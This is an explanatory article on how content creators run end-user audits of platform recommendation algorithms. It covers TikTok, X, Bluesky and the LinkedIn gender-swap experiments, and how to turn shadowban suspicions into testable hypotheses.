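# How content creators test recommendation algorithms for bias without access to the system

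## What a creator can see of a recommender, and what bias can mean

A recommender is the software that chooses and orders the posts each user of a platform sees. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and the timeline of Twitter (now X) as examples. Creators, the people who publish on such platforms, depend on recommenders for much of their audience. On TikTok, the For You feed delivers most views and shows posts to people who do not follow the creator. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) therefore describes the link between a creator's follower count and a post's audience as loose.

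Many creators suspect that a recommender shows their work to fewer people because of who they are or what they say. They cannot look inside the system, so they post, change something, post again and compare the numbers. This is an end-user audit, a test of an algorithm's behaviour that its users run without inside access. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) give the practice that name and stress that it grows out of ordinary use of a system.

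A formal external audit is a systematic test, with a stated method, by researchers, journalists or appointed auditors outside the company. Auditors may read source code, survey users, send a system large numbers of automated queries, run fake accounts (sock puppets) or hire people online to carry out set tasks. Hired testers may be ordinary users, but the researchers decide what they test. In an end-user audit, the users choose the question themselves, often in a public discussion, and change course as results come in. Nearly all audits of either kind work from a system's outputs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 auditing studies, only one of which had inspected source code directly, and notes that output tests can show how a system behaves without showing why.

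Creators test recommendation algorithms because their income depends on reach and platforms do not fully publish their rules. Puertas (2024), writing for the news site The Markup, interviewed Violet, a disabled creator whose TikTok account had been banned. Violet said that a ban on any marginalized creator "really affects their livelihood". When TikTok restored the account, nearly 500 of its more than 600 videos were gone. Each was labeled "Community Guidelines Violation", with no explanation of what in the video broke the guidelines. Violet could at least see that the videos were gone, whereas a creator whose videos stay up but reach fewer people has much less evidence to work with.

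### The route of a single post

An impression is one display of a post. Reach is the number of people the platform shows the post to. Someone who scrolls past the same post twice adds two impressions but counts once towards reach. Creators usually estimate their reach from impressions or views, and each platform has its own rule for what counts as a view.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides a typical recommender into moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. The order varies somewhat between platforms. TikTok moderates a video on upload, before it can become a candidate for anyone's feed, while X runs some filters before ranking and others after.

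When a viewer opens the app, the system first makes a quick, rough selection of candidates from the available posts, which can number in the billions, far too many to examine closely. In the 2025 version of X's code, which Bekavac and Mayer traced, this step gathers some 1,700 posts for one viewer. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that search the wider platform for posts the viewer might like. A post that rarely becomes a candidate will get few views, even if it ranks well whenever it does. Because creators can't see this selection, they can't tell whether a post with few views was rarely a candidate or was often a candidate but ranked badly.

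*Visibility Allocation Systems* (2025) distinguishes filters, which accept or reject each candidate, from ranking, which sorts the candidates that remain. Many filters have nothing to do with the creator's identity or opinions. For example, the 2025 X code drops duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, and posts the viewer has already seen. Some other filters enforce eligibility rules, which define what a platform will host but not recommend. Others act on visibility labels, which are tags a platform attaches to a post or account that can limit where it appears.

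Creators are also most likely to get a notice at the filtering stage. When TikTok makes a post ineligible for the For You feed, it says so in the post's analytics, and its *Content violations and bans* explains how to appeal from there. X offers a monthly report on labels to accounts that are at least a year old and post regularly. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) describes a report for July 2026, which showed that X had labelled 2 of 383 posts as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to non-followers, but did not identify the two posts. According to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), X has listed the labelled posts since the end of October, but only for accounts with the label on fewer than 5% of their posts in the period. Other accounts still get only a count, even though a larger share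 of their posts is affected.

A demotion is a platform's decision to show a post or account less without removing it. X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists several forms, including leaving a post out of search results, removing it from the For You and Following timelines, confining it to the author's profile, and moving it down among the replies. A shadowban is a demotion or hiding that the platform does not tell the affected user about, however mild or severe. Moving a post down a few places in the replies is a shadowban if X does not tell the author, but confining it to the author's profile is not if X does. Creators often use the word more loosely, for any fall in views they cannot explain, and platforms tend to avoid it. Roboin Blog observes that X does not use the term for its own practices, though X acknowledges some that most people would call shadowbanning.

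The posts that survive the filters go on to ranking. For each viewer and each post, a model predicts the probability of several reactions, such as a like, a reply or a share. The system multiplies each probability p by a weight w, which expresses how much the platform values that reaction, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The sum in X's 2025 code has 15 predictions. Such a sum can also include negative reactions. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter's 2023 formula put a high weight on the chance that a viewer would give negative feedback, such as marking a post as not interesting. A platform may then apply further multipliers to the score. X's 2025 defaults multiply it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow keeps about 56% of its score. The values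 X actually runs may differ from these defaults.

A change in the scoring weights can look like a punishment to a creator. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X updated its prediction model in January 2026 but kept the additive form of the score, and that the weights it published that August cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If the model predicts a 2% chance that a viewer will reply, replies add 0.27 to the score under the old weight and 0.10 under the new one. A creator whose posts depend on arguments in the comments would see them score lower relative to other posts, even if the system treated the creator's identity and views the same as before.

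Creators can count the likes and replies their posts receive, but they cannot see the predictions, the weights, or the competing posts. The competing posts matter because a post's score only counts relative to theirs. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), an unofficial reading of X's code, the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring, and puts 35 in the feed. A post ranked sixtieth for every viewer would get no impressions, even if its scores were barely below those of the posts shown. A post's views can also fall without any change in its own scores if other creators publish higher-scoring posts that week.

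The system then assembles the feed, usually with some adjustment for variety. TikTok says in its introduction to its recommendation system that it replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to one another, for example because they use the same sound. Meta says that Facebook makes it less likely that several posts from one page appear in a row. The creator sees data only after this stage, including views or impressions, likes, comments, shares, and often a breakdown of the audience by country, age or gender. These figures cover only the people the post reached, not those for whom the system considered the post and dropped it. If 80% of a video's viewers are men, the system may have offered it mostly to men, or it may have offered it to everyone and found that men were more likely to stay and watch.

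How the first viewers react to a post affects who sees it next. TikTok uses the behaviour of people with similar tastes to predict what a user will enjoy, and X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* lists blocks and mutes among the signals used for ranking. Small differences in reactions can therefore grow. Suppose a platform shows a post to successive batches of viewers and sizes each batch in proportion to the number of people in the previous one who liked the post. If two posts start with equal batches, and 12% of viewers like one while 10% like the other, the more popular post's sixth batch will be about two and a half times as large. Real systems are much more complicated, but they also use reactions to decide how widely to distribute a post.

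A view count therefore reflects both what the system did and what the audience did. Ibrahim and Girmay measure reach by views per follower because creators can observe it, but they concede that only the platform's internal logs could separate the system's effect from the audience's. People still rely on such counts. In a representative US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, users most commonly diagnosed their own shadowban from a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%).

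### Four things "biased against me" can mean

A creator who calls an algorithm biased may mean that it uses a trait such as gender directly, that it uses something correlated with the trait, that it has learned from viewers who react unequally, or that a moderation rule demotes a certain kind of content. All of these can be true of the same post, but they require different tests, and a test designed for one can easily miss another.

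Direct use of a trait is the simplest to state. TikTok does not recommend anything from account holders under 16, whatever the video contains. It publishes this rule and presents it as a safety measure, so direct use is not necessarily secret or wrongful. X's 2025 ranking model used the author's verification status as an input, though Bekavac and Mayer could not tell from the code how much it counted. Anyone can change that trait by buying a subscription with a blue checkmark. The natural test is to change the trait and keep everything else the same, as women on LinkedIn tried to do when they changed the gender on their profiles.

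A proxy is a signal that stands in for a trait the system does not use directly. The signals TikTok lists for a video include the author's language setting and the region the author posted it from. A system with no field for ethnicity could still give immigrants less reach if it ranked posts lower when the author's phone was set to another language. To test for this, a creator would have to change the language setting and keep the person and the video the same, since changing the profile's name or photograph would not reveal the effect. Even a clear result would be open to dispute, because language also helps predict whether viewers will understand a video, which a platform can reasonably want to know.

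Unequal audience reactions can cause the same loss of reach even when the system's inputs include neither the trait nor any obvious proxy for it. Suppose viewers swipe away a little sooner when a speaker has a foreign accent. A model trained to predict watch time will predict less of it for that speaker's videos, and they will rank lower. Hostility may work similarly. X treats it as a strong signal when someone posts to other accounts and those accounts block or mute them, although it says it uses no signal in isolation. A creator who attracts organised dislike could therefore lose reach among people who don't share it.

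The dispute over whether to call this bias in the algorithm is partly about words. TikTok describes its system as "impartial to the content it recommends", and a system can be impartial in the sense that it applies one formula to everybody, yet still pass on its viewers' prejudices. Shen and colleagues take a broader view and treat a system's inequitable outcomes along lines of class, race or gender as a matter for auditing. The distinction still matters for testing. A changed name or gender on a profile is visible to both viewers and the software, so a resulting change in reach does not show which of them responded. To find out, the creator must also check how people react once they see the post, and whether comparable posts with equal reactions get equal distribution.

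A moderation rule targets content. TikTok keeps whatever it considers unsuitable for a broad audience out of the For You feed, and such a rule may apply to a teacher who shows war footage as easily as to someone who posts violence for amusement. To test for such a rule, a creator should use the same account and vary the suspect word, image or topic, then look for a notice or for the post's absence from places where it would normally appear. Testing whether moderators enforce a neutral rule more harshly against some people requires different creators to post the same thing.

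Creators who receive a notice may still not know the reason for it. X's 2025 code includes filters that act on labels from Grok, the company's language model, but Bekavac and Mayer found no definition in the code of what counts as "spam" or "low quality". Grok makes that classification, and the rest of the system receives the label. A creator can therefore learn that a post is labelled as spam, and how the label affects its reach, without learning what about the post led to it.

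## How a suspicion becomes a hypothesis

Most creators who suspect a recommender of bias start from a number that is lower than they expected, without any notice or label. Mason McClellan, a student who appears in The Markup's *Shadow Bans, Dopamine Hits, and Viral Videos*, posted five short videos on TikTok one night during the pandemic and gained 50,000 followers. Within days he had a million. On 18 January 2021 he stopped gaining followers, and he lost about 200,000 within weeks.

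McClellan compared the bad weeks with the good ones and found nothing he had done to explain the change. He had not taken a break, altered his style or posted anything taboo. Many other creators reported a sudden drop on the same date, and Reddit users traded theories about the "Jan 18 suppression", including that TikTok had changed its algorithm without announcing it. TikTok declined to comment.

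By then, creators had noticed something surprising, made a comparison, proposed a cause and looked for others with the same experience, but they had not made a prediction that could turn out to be false. Some TikTok creators lose followers on any given day, and nearly everyone who gathers in a forum about a drop has had one, so the number of people there is weak evidence about the cause. The shared date is better evidence because unrelated drops should fall on different days. But once a date is well known, creators who lost followers a few days earlier or later may include themselves. If TikTok did change something on 18 January, an unusual number of drops should begin that day among accounts chosen without regard to who had complained. Anyone with old follower counts for those accounts could check.

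Creators often suspect that a drop in views was caused by whatever happened just before it. Rekdal (2022), in *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*, quotes a TikTok user who posted videos from Black Lives Matter protests and then went back to their normal content. Their views fell from thousands, if not hundreds of thousands, to barely 1,000, and the user found it "kind of hard to see it as anything but shadow banning". The timing is a reasonable clue, but it also fits other explanations. The protest videos may have attracted viewers who did not care for the user's normal content, or the earlier view counts may have been unusually high.

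Christian Barnes, another creator in The Markup's article, took three days off and came back to fewer views than normal. He tried everything he could think of, such as interacting with his followers and posting consistently, and after some weeks his audience returned. Because he had changed several things at once, he could not tell which had helped, or whether the views would have come back anyway. He still does not know what happened, but he now worries about losing views whenever he goes out of town.

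### Folk theories and algorithmic gossip

A folk theory is a user's informal explanation of how an algorithm works, built from experience and hearsay. It is called "folk" because ordinary users hold it, and it may be true or false. Barnes's worry about taking breaks and the belief that TikTok punishes people for protest videos both rest on folk theories.

In an influential early study, *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users which posts the News Feed had left out. More than half had not known that software was filtering their feed, and participants had often assumed that friends were choosing to hide posts from them. Creators now risk the opposite mistake of blaming the software when people have lost interest.

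In 2021, Michael Ann DeVito proposed a scale with four levels for how developed a folk theory of an algorithm is. At the first level, a user knows only that the algorithm exists. At the second, the user believes that it causes some effect, such as lower reach, but doesn't know how. At the third, the user has theories about parts of the mechanism, for example, that the system counts comments. At the fourth, the user has theories about how the parts fit together, for example, that comments count for more than likes. A creator who says "the algorithm hates me" is at the second level. To design a test, the creator must reach the third, because a test has to change something specific.

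Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues (2023) explain in *Content Moderation Folk Theories and Perceptions of Platform Spirit* that users build these theories partly from their own experience on the platform and partly from articles and discussions. Sophie Bishop studied how beauty vloggers on YouTube swapped theories and strategies to keep their views and income steady. Bishop (2019) called this "algorithmic gossip" and saw gossip as a way for people with little formal power to share useful information. Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, prefers "algorithmic folklore", meaning beliefs about moderation that users pass on informally and that may conflict with official accounts. Gossip spreads good observations quickly but obscures their source, so a creator who hears the same thing from ten people may not know how many of them saw it happen.

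Nadia Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021). The users believed that the algorithm suppressed content connected with marginalised identities, including race, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ+ identity. The researchers called this the "identity strainer" theory because users pictured the algorithm as holding some kinds of people back. The theory does not specify how this happens. The algorithm could use a trait directly or through a proxy, viewers could be prejudiced, or a moderation rule could be responsible, so anyone who wants to test the theory has to choose one of these explanations first.

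### What users count as proof

*Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022), a report by Gabriel Nicholas for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, draws on a survey of 1,205 US social media users. Of these, 274 believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. Among that group, 44% had come to this conclusion because their engagement fell, and 42% had done so by checking from a second account.

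Both percentages come from the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022) and describe only people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year, not social media users in general. These 274 people could choose up to two answers about what had first made them realise or suspect it, so many of the roughly 120 people who make up the 44% may also be among the roughly 115 who make up the 42%. The survey set a quota of 300 for this group, so its size doesn't show how common the belief is. A better measure is the 9.2% who said it had happened to them in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* gives the base for that figure as 1,006 people.

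A drop in likes shows that fewer people reacted to a post, but not why. Checking from a second account is a narrower test, but it can sometimes establish whether a particular viewer can find the post in a particular place.

Thakur, in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, reports that 39% of respondents who believed they had been shadowbanned attributed it to their political views and 29% to their positions on social issues. These respondents were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender, so they included groups that often see themselves as political opponents. One would expect this pattern if people attribute falling numbers to whatever they already think the platform is biased against, but also if platforms demoted several kinds of content at once. The survey recorded beliefs, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

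Daniel Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed and interviewed marginalised users of different races, genders and sexual orientations for *"What are you doing, TikTok?"* (2024). Some participants thought platforms were deliberately suppressing people like them. Participants tested each other's suspicions and reported back, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation", according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Shadowbanning* (2024). Ibrahim and Girmay cite Delmonaco's study among those in which users treated a gap in views between comparable posts as definitive proof.

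A gap in views between similar posts is weak evidence of bias, because posts that look comparable to their creator may differ in ways that matter to viewers, such as how quickly they get to the point. Even if the platform did cause the gap, that would not show that anyone intended it, since a ranking model can lower a group's reach without any employee deciding that it should. Users who check each other's posts can correct some errors, for instance by finding that a supposedly hidden post is visible, but they are less likely to correct a shared assumption about what a low view count means.

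### What experience finds

People who have encountered prejudice elsewhere often know where to look for it in software. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched 23 people look for harmful bias, first in hour-long interviews using Google Images and then through diaries kept for 14 days. Seventeen drew on earlier encounters with bias, and eleven of those referred to their own identity. A plus-size participant noticed how little body size varied in the results for "group of people". Another had noticed that Facebook suggested the reaction "beautiful" only on stories that showed a woman, a feminine figure or a pet. An outside auditor could easily test for that pattern but might not think to look for it.

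Experience also affected what the participants saw. In the results for "beautiful woman", one found every race represented and another found no variety in skin tone. Ten participants said it was hard to know whether a bias was there. Participants filed 160 diary reports, of which 84 included evidence or a suggestion that an algorithm was involved. The researchers had asked for examples of bias and paid $5 for each report, up to $30, so the total does not measure how common bias is. Image search is also easier to judge than a post's reach, because search results appear side by side, while a creator never sees the feeds that left the post out.

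The participants were most careful in groups. In a workshop, some discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending videos by or for men to someone learning game design. They wanted to know the person's age, gender and previous searches, and whether the browser was in private mode. These are possible confounders, which are differences between the compared cases that could explain the result. A creator who lists them before a test can try to hold them constant.

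Suspicions collected from users have also led to solid findings. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), reporters interviewed 20 people who believed that Instagram had blocked or demoted their content. The interviewees disagreed on what a shadowban was, but they described problems the reporters could check, such as disappearing comments, broken links and dips in views. The reporters then simulated user behaviour with nearly 100 accounts and found that Instagram heavily demoted nongraphic images of war, and that it deleted captions and hid comments without notifying anyone.

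Leaked documents also give the identity strainer theory some support. In March 2020 the news site The Intercept published internal TikTok documents that told moderators to keep creators with "ugly facial looks", an "abnormal body shape" or "too many wrinkles" out of the For You feed. TikTok said the rules had been an attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use. Rekdal points out that the documents did not mention bullying and gave the retention of new users as the reason. Users who thought TikTok held back people with certain looks had been right for a time, but the documents concerned instructions to human moderators, not something a recommender had learned. Testing only the ranking model for bias could have missed this.

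### Where folk theories mislead

Users can rarely find out whether a suspicion was correct. Reddit is an exception, because users can ask a bot on one of its forums whether the site has shadowbanned them. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such enquiries over a decade. Only 3,247 of them, or 3.4%, came from users whom Reddit had shadowbanned.

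The result shows how weak the usual grounds for suspicion are. When Suchow and colleagues surveyed 500 of the people who had asked, the most common ground was less engagement than expected, which 16% mentioned. Some people had noticed technical glitches that a shadowban could not have caused. But the result does not mean that 97% of creators' complaints elsewhere are unfounded. Reddit's shadowban hides everything a user posts, and the count leaves out milder measures, including secretly removing single posts. Asking the bot also takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to ask even when a ban is unlikely.

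Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and remember evidence that fits what one already believes, can protect a theory once someone holds it. Mayworm and colleagues interviewed 24 people from marginalised groups who disagreed with a platform's removal of their posts or accounts. Their theories typically began with a bad experience of moderation connected to their identity. That experience lowered their opinion of the platform, and the theory then lowered it further. Such a user may take the next post that does poorly as more proof and the next one that does well as an exception. Mayworm and colleagues still argue that platforms should use these theories to find faults in their moderation, and a theory can be useful for that even if its holder is too sure of it.

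Other theories can explain any outcome. *Are You Being Shadowbanned?*, a guide from the opinion blog Starfire Codes, lists controversial topics, criticism of the platform, links to competitors, rapid follower growth, and engagement from other shadowbanned accounts as possible triggers. Any of these could be real, but together they cover so much ordinary activity that a creator whose views have fallen will nearly always find one in the past week, whether or not the platform did anything.

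A suspicion becomes a testable hypothesis when it predicts something that a rival explanation does not. In late May 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, TikTok posts with the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd appeared to have no views. Black creators had protested against suppression earlier that month, and many people took the zeros as deliberate. TikTok apologised and said that only the display was at fault and that the posts had received billions of views. The zeros fit both explanations, so a creator needed other evidence, such as whether strangers were liking and commenting on the posts. Strangers should have been doing so if only the counter was broken, but not if TikTok was hiding the posts.

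This uncertainty creates a market for advice. Tinuade Oyelowo, a Brooklyn artist whom The Markup interviewed, struggled to reach 500 followers on TikTok. She tried a month-long video challenge and "follow trains", whose members agree to follow back anyone who follows them, and joined a private Facebook group whose leader, a marketer, promised to reveal the secret of success. Then, she said, things picked up "without me doing anything". If the same growth had come after a week of following the marketer's advice, it would have looked like proof that the advice worked. Sellers can collect testimonials from everyone whose numbers happened to rise, and they have little reason to publish the cases where nothing changed. Buyers also spend time on the advice, which is part of what *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls invisible digital labor. Platforms could reduce the demand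 by explaining more, but they have often responded with flat denials, which the scholar Kelley Cotter calls "black box gaslighting" when they make users doubt what they know.

### Writing a theory so that it can fail

*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of how fans organise to influence algorithms, notes that users could make their folk theories more reliable by testing and revising them. The first step is to say what the theory rules out. For example, a creator who makes cooking videos might post a few clips from a protest and then see the cooking videos do badly. "TikTok shadowbanned me for the protest" could mean at least two things, and the videos might also have done badly without TikTok doing anything unusual.

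| What may have happened | What the creator should then see |
|---|---|
| TikTok demotes protest videos | Protest videos get fewer views than they otherwise would, and cooking videos do as well as before |
| TikTok demotes the whole account for a while after a protest video | Cooking videos posted soon after a protest video get fewer views than other cooking videos |
| The protest videos attracted followers who do not care about cooking | Cooking videos get fewer views, and the people who do see them skip them sooner |

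The fact that the cooking videos were the ones that lost views counts against the first row as a full explanation. The explanations in the second and third rows both predict a fall in cooking views, but they predict different viewer behavior. That behavior is only a clue to which explanation is right, because a demotion can also change who is left watching.

Suppose the creator tests the second row. A usable prediction would be: "Of my next 20 cooking videos, ten will go up the day after a protest video and ten the day after another cooking video. Forty-eight hours after posting, the median view count of the videos that followed a protest video will be at least 30% lower than that of the other ten." The median is the middle value, so one viral video has little effect on it.

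The creator should write the prediction down before posting anything. If the gap is only 5%, or the videos posted after a protest do better, the prediction has failed, and it would be cheating to switch from views to likes or to leave out the video that did too well. A failed prediction would not rule out a smaller penalty, or one that TikTok applies only to some protest videos, and a successful one would not show whether TikTok or the viewers caused the gap. The creator should also look through old view counts before choosing the 30% figure, because if the cooking videos routinely vary between 500 and 50,000 views, two groups of ten could easily differ by that much with no penalty.

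## Posting experiments that compare reach

In a posting experiment, such as the test of the cooking videos, a creator publishes posts, varies one thing and compares how many people each post reaches. Creators mostly use four designs. They compare one account before and after a change, publish two similar posts that differ in one feature, have different accounts publish the same post, or change a trait such as gender on their own profile (the profile-swap test). In 2025, dozens of women on LinkedIn used such experiments to test whether the site showed men's posts to more people. Many reported large gains in reach from presenting as men. LinkedIn replied that it does not use gender to rank posts.

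### One account, before and after

The simplest design compares a single account's reach before and after a change. The person, the followers and the posting history stay nearly the same, so the comparison avoids most of the differences between two creators. But anything else that happens around the date of the change can look like its effect.

Felice Ayling, a branding consultant, changed her LinkedIn gender setting to male in the summer of 2025 and forgot about it within a day. Rosseinsky reports in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* that when Ayling checked her statistics that November, her impressions had more than doubled, although she had kept writing in the same way. Forgetting about the change made the test stronger, because a creator watching for a result may post more often or answer comments faster. Ayling still called it "in no way scientific", since so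 many other things could have varied.

LinkedIn itself was changing during those months. Telford reported in The Washington Post article *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Tim Jurka, LinkedIn's vice president of engineering, wrote in August that the company had "more recently" brought large language models into the systems that classify and distribute posts. Richard van der Blom, who publishes a report on LinkedIn, told the podcast Creator Science that the algorithm went through a "fundamental restructure" at the end of the year. Such a change can increase the reach of some accounts and reduce that of others, whatever gender their owners have chosen.

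A weekly total of impressions is a particularly loose measure, because it also goes up if someone posts more often or happens to write something better. A reporter at the news agency AFP, for example, changed her settings to male and found that her posts gained thousands more impressions than in the week before, according to the AFP story that SpaceDaily carried.

Rachel Maron, co-founder of the AI company Trustable, removed her pronouns one week, changed her gender setting to male the next, and reposted content on AI governance. The content had previously drawn fewer than 150 impressions, and this time it drew 30,717. That increase, more than two-hundredfold, is too large to be the usual effect of the setting. Telford's review of hundreds of posts and comments found both women and men who had switched and seen no meaningful change. Something else probably caused most of Maron's increase,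 such as an early share by someone with a large following or the attention gender-swapping was getting at the time.

### Two posts that differ in one feature

Creators can also keep the profile the same and vary the post. This method suits testing for a suspected moderation rule, or for a suspected proxy in the writing, such as tone. Followers who have just read a post will not react to it the same way a second time, so creators usually compare posts that are similar but not identical.

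Similar posts can differ widely in reach for no visible reason. Herrington's *I Analyzed 74 LinkedIn Posts and Found One Thing That Predicts Performance* describes posts by one author, in one category and at the same posting time, some of which drew 107,000 impressions and others 575. With that much variation, comparing a single pair of posts provides almost no evidence about bias.

Creators can also easily vary more than one feature by accident. In *Manning Up On LinkedIn*, Hite compared two posts that each shared an article from McKnight's, a news source on long-term care. Hite had ChatGPT optimise both drafts for length and reach, and asked it to make the second sound "like a man wrote it". The second post had fewer emojis and more assertive wording, but it also came from a profile that Hite had switched to male. If it did better, the reason could be the profile, the tone, the message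 or the day. Hite decided there was too little data to call the switch a true hack.

If Hite had left the profile unchanged, the test could not have detected whether the ranking model used gender directly, but it would have been a better test of tone. Even then, a repeated advantage for the masculine version could have arisen because either the ranking model or readers favoured the style.

### The same post from different accounts

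When two people publish identical text at the same moment, a gap in reach can't come from the timing or the writing, but it could come from almost any other difference between the accounts, including their followers, their posting history and their owners' reputations. The test that set off the LinkedIn dispute used this design.

Cindy Gallop, a marketing executive turned entrepreneur, had been on LinkedIn for 20 years when her impressions dropped sharply in 2025. That June, she and Jane Evans, another founder, got two men, Matt Lawton and Stephen McGinnis, to post the same text as they did at the same time. The women had over 154,000 followers between them, and the men about 9,400. *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, a petition by Evans (2025), gives each post's reach as a percentage of the person's follower count: 0.6% for Gallop, 8% for Evans, 51% for McGinnis and 143% for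 Lawton, whose post reached more people than he had followers. *Do professional platforms like you better as a man?* (Russo, 2026) swaps the two women's figures, but Telford reports that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, which fits Evans's version because Gallop has more than 140,000 followers.

Measuring reach as a percentage of followers makes large, old accounts look bad, because someone who has collected followers for 20 years will have many who no longer open the site. But the men also did better in absolute terms. Gallop reached 800 people and Evans reached 8% of her roughly 14,000 followers, for a total of about 1,900. The two men had 9,400 followers between them and reached 51% and 143% of their respective follower counts, which comes to at least 4,800 people regardless of how the followers were divided.

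Evans writes that the experiment "wasn't designed to test gender", though many retellings present it that way. She and Gallop were already sure about gender and wanted to know who could say what. The text contained all the words that, by Evans's account, the Trump administration had banned from the National Security Agency's website, plus a few, such as "goddess" and "feminist", that she and Gallop suspected LinkedIn of suppressing. Because all four accounts posted the same text, the words alone cannot explain the gap in reach. To test whether the words mattered, each person would also have had to publish a comparable post without them. If the words reduced the women's reach by a larger percentage than the men's, that would support the idea that LinkedIn penalizes some people for saying things that it lets others say.

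Evans concluded that the test had exposed proxy bias. That is possible, but the proxy would have to be something about the accounts, since the text was the same. For instance, LinkedIn might have learned from earlier posts that an account writes about women in business and then shown its new posts to a narrower audience. Direct use of gender or unequal reactions from readers would explain the result just as well. The result could also be due to chance. If gender made no difference and all four people had the same prospects, both men would still beat both women in one out of six such tests.

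A study of Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a feed with its own algorithm, shows how much an account's history can matter. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) recorded the top 50 posts of public feeds about every ten minutes and looked for identical texts that different authors posted within two hours of each other. They found 64,853 such sets across 250 feeds. In a third of the sets, one copy made the top 50 while another did not. When one author had appeared in the feed before and the other had not, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Newcomers with more followers than their competitors still lost 74% of the comparisons.

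The feeds that Wang and Singhal studied are mostly black boxes, so the pattern does not prove that history caused the gaps, and LinkedIn's feed may work differently. But creators who run this test often match accounts by follower count, or treat a larger following as an advantage that makes a poor result stronger evidence of bias. On Bluesky, recent appearances on a feed were a better guide than follower count. Gallop's reach had collapsed before the June test, so her account may have started at a disadvantage unrelated to that post, though the collapse itself would still need explaining. Gallop took the results to LinkedIn, which opened an investigation that came to nothing, according to TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*.

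### Swapping the profile

A profile swap keeps the account, its followers and its history, so it can test whether the algorithm uses a trait directly, as long as the creator changes only that trait. On LinkedIn, the cleanest version changes only the gender setting, which readers of a post do not see. Social Media Today points out that human behavior may not explain a jump in reach after a change to that setting alone. Readers can see a new name, photo or set of pronouns, so their reactions could explain a change in reach after those swaps.

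The women who made the switch in autumn 2025 changed very different things. Some of the results below come from Hinchliffe's *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (2025) and Sifted's *What women 'bro-coding' their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe's tech industry* (2025).

| Person | What changed | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
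| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting, with the same name, pronouns and photo | Impressions up 914% in two weeks | Sifted |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Gender, name and photo, for 48 hours | Reach up | Rosseinsky |
| Simone Bonnett | Gender, name, pronouns and photo | Impressions up 300% | TechFinitive |
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and old posts | Impressions up about 400% in a week | Rosseinsky |
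| Frank Dias | Gender, from male to female | Engagement down | TechFinitive |

Kamales Lardi, who heads a consulting firm, told Sifted that her LinkedIn impressions rose by 421% within a few days after she changed her gender on the site. She had assumed that LinkedIn was shadowbanning her for criticising tech billionaires.

Taylor's and Ranger's results are the best evidence here that LinkedIn uses the gender setting directly, because they changed only that setting. Each is still a before-and-after comparison on one account, with that design's weaknesses. If LinkedIn gave men's posts a fixed advantage, nearly every woman who switched to male should have gained and nearly every man who switched to female should have lost. But Sifted reports that some women saw no jump, and that some men lost engagement while others noticed little or no change. People whose numbers rise sharply are also more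 likely to post about it and to hear from a journalist.

Ratcliffe, a sleep coach, found that posts under her own name, Nicole, had engagement rates of 10 to 20% but reached only a few hundred people, while her reach as "Nick" rose even when engagement was low. It looks as if LinkedIn limited her reach as Nicole despite her readers' enthusiasm, but wider distribution for any reason could produce the same pattern. An engagement rate is usually highest when a post reaches only a creator's keenest followers, and it falls as the post spreads to strangers.

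Megan Cornish's test became the best known. Cornish, a licensed clinical social worker who advises mental health companies on communications, had noticed that her reach had fallen. To find out when the decline began, she sorted her 46 best-performing posts of the past year by date. She then changed her gender setting to male, rewrote her headline and About section, and had ChatGPT rework old posts that had done badly into a more "agentic" style, which stresses achievement and assertiveness.

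Outlets report different increases in impressions. Scoop Upworthy's *Woman changed her gender on LinkedIn as an experiment*, which quotes Cornish's Substack post, gives 415%, or just over five times as many impressions as before. Rosseinsky reports 399%, Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn are changing their account to 'male'* reports 400%, and Telford writes that impressions quadrupled. Quadrupling is a 300% increase, so "quadrupled" probably comes from misreading a figure near 400%.

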